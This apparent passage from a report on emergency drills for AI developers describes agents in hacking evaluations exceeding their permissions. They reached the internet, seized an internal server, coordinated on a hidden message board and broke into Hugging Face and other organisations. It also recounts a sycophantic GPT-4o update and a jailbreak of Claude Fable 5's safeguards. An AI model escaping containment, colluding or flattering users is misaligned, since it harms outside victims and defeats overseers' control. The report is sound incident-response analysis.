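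The scenario was also too narrow, because it considered only influenza. It started in the seventh week, so participants couldn't practise stopping the virus early. None of the UK's four nations had held a drill for a pandemic caused by a new disease, so before Covid-19 nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

Officials had discussed quarantine eight months before Cygnus in Exercise Alice, a smaller drill about an outbreak of MERS. They talked about how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, and they agreed on 12 actions, including a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department didn't assign any of the actions to anyone, and it never completed the comparison. Nobody at the department combined the two drills' scenarios by asking how to slow a new disease that had spread as widely as the influenza in Cygnus.

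People who might have pressed for repairs often didn't know what the drills had found. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the groups that plan for emergencies in each area, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association saw the Cygnus report only after another organisation took legal action in 2020, and it didn't learn that Alice had taken place until 2022.

The Inquiry recommends a national pandemic drill at least every three years, with outside experts challenging the organisers' plans. It also wants governments to publish the findings of every civil emergency drill within three months and an action plan that names who will do what within six, except where national security prevents it. It believes that the country would have been "far better prepared" had it acted on the lessons of earlier drills. This seems likely, though nobody can measure it. Acting on all 22 lessons from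 Cygnus would have helped care homes but might still have left the country without mass testing.

### What carries over to AI developers

Finding faults is probably the benefit of drills that transfers best from other fields to AI developers, because it doesn't depend on having many similar emergencies. If a drill reveals that the person designated in the plan has left the company, the company can appoint a replacement that day. An AI developer's systems and staff also change quickly, so it will probably have more such faults to find than a hospital with a settled routine.

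Pass rates carry over to AI developers much less well. With 95 drills of a similar task, Foote and colleagues could estimate the city's pass rate to within about eight percentage points. A developer that passes three of four drills can only place its true rate between about 19% and 99%, and that rate may have changed by the fourth drill if the model and the plan changed. The developer would learn more by asking what went wrong in the drill it failed.

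Hospital staff failed about a fifth of the 2016 drills on a familiar task that they could usually finish in about ten minutes. Withdrawing a model involves more people and less familiar steps, and a developer's staff may be following a plan written for a model the company no longer sells. It would be surprising if they did better on their first attempt. But a developer has far fewer people to train than a city's hospitals do, so it may improve quickly.

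The design of the hospital drills could work almost unchanged for testing the first steps of a response. An outside body could send the same invented report of a dangerous prompting method to every frontier AI developer, as New York sent the same kinds of patient to 49 hospitals. One or two people at each company would know about the drill and could stop it before anyone restricted a real model. The outside body could see whether the report reached someone with authority, and how long that took. If several companies lost the report in the same way, they could share the fix.

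In both the avian influenza drills and Cygnus, people had prepared for a familiar danger, and their preparations didn't fit a different one. A developer should therefore base some drills on evidence that fits none of the categories in its safety framework, such as a report that a model is secretly copying itself.

A developer also has to fix the faults a drill finds before its plan goes out of date. Britain had completed only 8 of 22 lessons after 44 months, but most of the lessons still applied because hospitals and care homes change slowly. An AI developer would have replaced the models in the drill long before then, and many of the people who took part would have left.

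The most likely cause of delayed repairs at a developer is a product launch, which would need the same engineers. The company could guard against this by making the most serious repairs a condition of the next release, so that managers have a reason to finish them.

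## What real AI incidents have shown about response plans

A real incident tests a response plan in conditions a drill can't match, because customers actually lose a service or another company gets hacked. But nobody sets criteria beforehand for judging the response, and most of what the public learns comes from the company that responded. Two of the incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved models that had already been released. In several others, models being tested gained access to other organisations' computers.

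### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of the company's two accounts. The longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates:

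- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts to release the update, and finishes on Friday.
- Sunday 27 April: after two days of watching early use and feedback, staff are sure that something is wrong. Late that night they change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the harm quickly.
- Monday 28 April: they begin a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours.
- Friday 2 May: OpenAI publishes the longer account.

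The response went fairly well. Staff noticed the fault within two days of finishing the release, applied a quick partial fix and then rolled back the update. The rollback worked because the earlier version gave more balanced answers. It probably also did OpenAI less harm than most withdrawals would, since customers had had only a few days to start relying on the update.

OpenAI rolled back the faulty version slowly to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. If traffic moved back at an even rate, the average user spent another 12 hours with that version. That delay is tolerable for flattery, especially once the system prompt had changed, but it would be long for a model that was helping people design pathogens. OpenAI doesn't say whether staff could have gone faster in an emergency, but a live drill on a duplicate service could test this.

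The worst failure was a misjudgment before the release. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But the formal tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Afterwards OpenAI promised to let doubts of this kind block a release, to test for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let users opt in to trying some updates early. These changes should help OpenAI prevent or explain the next bad update, but none would speed up a rollback.

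### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a new model because the US government ordered it to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the company's statement on the day of the order give this sequence:

- Tuesday 9 June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gives a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.
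- Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time: the order arrives and takes effect immediately. Anthropic announces that it must disable both models for all customers.
- Friday 26 June: the government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- Tuesday 30 June: the government lifts the controls after 18 days.
- Wednesday 1 July: customers can use Fable 5 again.

The order was an export control that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern.

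Anthropic traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. On that evidence, the bypass was real but added little danger. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, and the letter didn't give the government's reasoning for comparison.

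Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it had to shut off access for everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to keep using the model. Restricting only some users is one of the milder deployment corrections in the framework by O'Brien and colleagues, but Anthropic couldn't use it here. A drill could have exposed this gap with almost any request to limit access to one group, such as "keep the model available only to hospitals, starting in an hour".

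The shutdown itself worked. By the next day, Bloomberg Government reported that access was off for all customers. This is good evidence that a frontier AI developer can withdraw a leading model at very short notice. It's weaker evidence that a developer could do the same with a model people have relied on for a year. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

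The government made the decision in this incident, so it hardly tested Anthropic's own decision-making. But a response plan should also cover decisions imposed by a government, and the letter would make a good inject for a drill. It arrived on a Friday evening, gave no details and applied immediately. It also covered the company's own foreign employees, so some of the engineers who maintain the safeguards might have lost access to the model they had to repair. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

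Judging the evidence took most of the 18 days. Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the report, and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Anthropic attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

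- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different tasks it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily somebody could find out about it.

Going by Anthropic's evidence, the technique in the Amazon report would have scored low on the first of these. The scale will save time only if companies and governments score the same jailbreak similarly. They could check this by separately scoring the same invented report and comparing the results.

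Anthropic also promised to have a team watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and to notify the government of significant findings. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, it will start deploying preliminary measures "upon confirmation of severity". This commitment doesn't cover the period before confirmation, when staff may think there's a one in three chance of serious danger. The earlier arithmetic on thresholds suggested that a temporary limit that causes little disruption can be worthwhile at much lower odds.

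### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how a frontier AI developer responded to an incident.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July incident are unaware of the board and its significance |
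| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity | On-call staff trace it to the hacking evaluation and advise that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring triggers an alert after a shared internal server fails | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control, then take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The server is back, with the known weakness blocked | Hacking evaluations resume |
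| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | None from OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual account activity | At 17:37 staff begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation completely |
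| 21 July | | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

OpenAI noticed that something was wrong well before the break-in, when its monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but staff misjudged what the alerts meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

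The agents were supposed to be hacking, which helps explain the June decision. An alert about hacking during a hacking test looks like a sign that the test is working. Still, stopping the run would have cost little, since no customer depended on it. For example, if a day's pause wastes $100,000 of computing and letting a real escape continue does $20 million of damage on average, staff should stop the run when they think the chance of a real escape is above 0.5%, even if they still think an escape is unlikely.

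The internal team's observations in May would have raised that estimate considerably. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the message board and its importance weren't apparent to the leaders handling the July incident. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone tried to tell them. Organisers who plant weak signals for different people to connect should therefore give some signals to research teams as well as security analysts.

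The restart on 7 July was probably the most damaging decision. Staff had removed the shared credentials, blocked the weakness they knew about and reported it to the server software's maker. These were good repairs, but they only addressed the route the agents had used, and the agents kept looking for others. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Running a few closely watched agents against the rebuilt server for a day might have revealed the problem before the full evaluation resumed.

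When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had taken a server offline because its own agents had seized control of it. Yet when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a possible victim. Calling this negligent would be harsh, since many other people could have been running such agents. But asking "could this be ours?" takes almost no effort, and organisers could build a drill around that question by giving staff another company's announcement.

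On 19 July, staff took just over five and a half hours after the alert to stop the first runs. During that time the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems, including some that belonged to the tool that had raised the alert. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The 5 July alert also came on a Sunday, and the 27 June alert on a Saturday. Three alerts are too few to establish a pattern, but agents work through the weekend, when most staff are off, which is a good reason to hold some drills then.

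Shutting down the models took longer still. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the family of research models that drove the attack. Six days later, it found another version from the same family still running with little traffic. The people running a drill can check whether a developer's list of running models is complete by hiding a harmless test copy and seeing whether staff find it.

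OpenAI did much better at notification. It contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials and disclosed the incident publicly a day later. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had found the same storage account. Neither company could have established the connection as quickly alone.

### Checking OpenAI's account

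OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board in about five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. That is an average of more than nine a minute, so only software could have read them in time to help.

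Outsiders can learn little about the response plan from METR's investigation, because its scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned reforms. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or set out to confirm its claims. OpenAI used the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the public record of who decided what, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. That record is fairly credible where it embarrasses the company, as with the decision of 27 June, but OpenAI's claims about what its new safeguards would have done deserve more caution.

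OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitors used in its later investigation specifically to recognise this kind of behaviour. If the current system shares those improvements, this incident is not a fully independent test of it. The team had also received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue, so an extra day's warning would have helped only if staff had judged it differently.

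### Hugging Face's side of the response

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts connected the signals. Staff then removed the intruder, replaced the affected credentials and reported the incident to the police. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

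One step of Hugging Face's response failed unexpectedly. Staff sent a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to leading commercial AI models for help analysing it. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

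A frontier AI developer's own safeguards could also block its staff from analyzing an attack, so staff should try the analysis in a drill, using a realistic log. Developers could also arrange in advance to give companies under attack access that the safeguards don't block. Without that access, the safeguards slow down the victims, while the attacker, as Hugging Face points out, isn't bound by any usage policy.

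### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run

OpenAI is adding a procedure to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan for handling misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. It promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate, name the teams that must take part, and decide who may pause work, isolate systems, notify other organisations and approve a restart. A tabletop drill can find several of these gaps in the plan in an afternoon.

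Under the new rules, OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts go to people on call around the clock. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is building software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers. Meeting both 30-minute targets would stop a run within an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

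This is a large improvement because the run should now stop unless somebody can show that it's safe, whereas in June it continued unless somebody could show that it was dangerous.

But the rule depends heavily on what counts as a false positive. On 27 June the tool correctly detected something sweeping the network, and staff correctly traced it to a hacking evaluation. A responder who saw the same alert today could decide that hacking is expected in such an evaluation and sincerely record a false positive. OpenAI could check whether this would happen by sending its on-call staff a similar alert in an unannounced drill. If half of them let the run continue, the rule needs rewriting.

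Promises about notification also need testing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days later. It afterwards called its response "not good enough". Hugging Face had heard from OpenAI within a day. One difference is that Hugging Face was already investigating a break-in and had announced it, so OpenAI knew whom to call and had reason to expect questions. When a victim hasn't noticed anything, nobody outside the company is pressing it to call, and staff can easily spend weeks checking the facts first. Drill organisers could therefore choose a victim that doesn't yet know about the incident, preferably a foreign government for which the company has no emergency number.

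### Anthropic's search through its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* gives the dates. Anthropic began reviewing its records on Thursday 23 July and suspended all its hacking evaluations that day, after seeing signs that models might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three cases in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. It told the organisations and its evaluation partner on Monday 27 July. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which urges other developers to do similar reviews.

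Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking. It stopped the evaluations before it had confirmed a single break-in, as a plan should require when stopping causes little disruption. Its delay from Friday to Monday in telling the victims is harder to assess, since staff may have needed the time to establish whose systems had been broken into. Anthropic could still have sent a short warning on Friday and the details later.

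The earliest incident dated from April, and nobody noticed it for at least twelve weeks. The volume of records helps to explain the delay, since Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs (Fortune, 2026). If each of the three incidents involved a single run, someone reading 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. Occasional spot checks are unlikely to catch something this rare, so a developer needs software that searches every run. Drill organisers can test the software by planting an invented record of a break-in among the real ones.

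The evaluations also took place partly outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. A developer's plan and practice calls therefore have to include outside testers as well as cloud providers, because the testers may be the only people able to stop a run at that moment.

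ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the changes Anthropic described on 31 August cover containment, monitoring, the models themselves and the rules for outside testers, and that the company is moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic was resuming its tests while its own in-depth analysis was still under way, and it was planning an independent review with METR. OpenAI's experience on 7 July is a reason for care about restarting, although Anthropic had suspended its tests for several weeks rather than two days and had changed much more than one server. METR's review could usefully cover the response and the decision to restart, which the OpenAI investigation left out.

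### Whether drills played any part

OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised drills at one time, but the accounts of these incidents don't show whether any rehearsal helped. The longer account of the GPT-4o rollback, Anthropic's account of restoring Fable 5, Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's description of its response to the July incident don't mention a drill. OpenAI's plan of action includes automatic checks of whether security controls still work, but no promise to run drills for the people who use them.

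These incidents can therefore show which steps a drill should test, but not whether drills work. Anthropic had promised exercises and then found three break-ins within about a day of starting to look. Exercises may have helped it find them that quickly, but the speed could just as well have come from good search tools. OpenAI may have started slowly in July because it hadn't rehearsed, or because it had rehearsed for a different emergency.

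Companies could make future incidents much more informative by adding two lines to their public reports, stating when staff last rehearsed each step of the response and whether that rehearsal found the same fault. After a dozen incidents, outsiders could roughly compare how often rehearsed and unrehearsed steps failed, which they can't do now.

### Allowing for hindsight

The on-call staff at OpenAI on 27 June lacked the hindsight that readers of the table of events have. They saw one alert among an unknown number that month. Their mistake is more understandable if they had correctly dismissed a thousand similar alerts before it than if they had dismissed three, but OpenAI hasn't said in its account of the response how many there were. Without that number, outsiders can fairly criticise the rule the staff were following, but they can't say much about how carefully the staff applied it.

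It also isn't fair to criticise a drill programme for leaving out a scenario in which hundreds of agents organised themselves through an internal software server. In April 2026, that scenario would have seemed silly to most managers. They would have been right to choose a likelier one, because for every strange scenario that later comes true, many never do.

A more general version of the scenario would have been sensible at the time. Anyone who ran hacking evaluations could have asked what staff would do if an alert turned out to come from one. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues had already listed authorised security tests among the harmless events that staff must tell apart from real incidents. A developer could also have practised restricting a model to some of its users, which was a standard option, even though few people would have predicted an order based on nationality three days after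 a launch. A useful way to check any lesson from an incident is to ask whether somebody could have written the scenario beforehand without knowing the ending.

Organisers can also test how much their judgement of the original decision depends on hindsight. They could take the alert of 27 June, change the names and technical details, and mix it with twenty ordinary alerts from the same month. Analysts who don't know which alert matters then decide which runs to stop. If most of them stop the disguised run and few of the others, the original decision was a mistake that better staff or training could have prevented. If they let it continue, or stop everything, the alert didn't contain enough information, and the company should improve it before blaming the people who read it.

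A drill based on a real incident has to change the details, and not only to hide the answer. After July 2026, every security team at a frontier AI developer will be watching for agents that leave each other messages, so a drill that closely repeats the Hugging Face incident will be easy to pass, as the nuclear plants' familiar accidents were. A more useful drill would keep the difficult decision, whether to stop a test that seemed to be behaving as intended, and put it somewhere that nobody is watching, such as a biology evaluation or a model that writes the company's own software.
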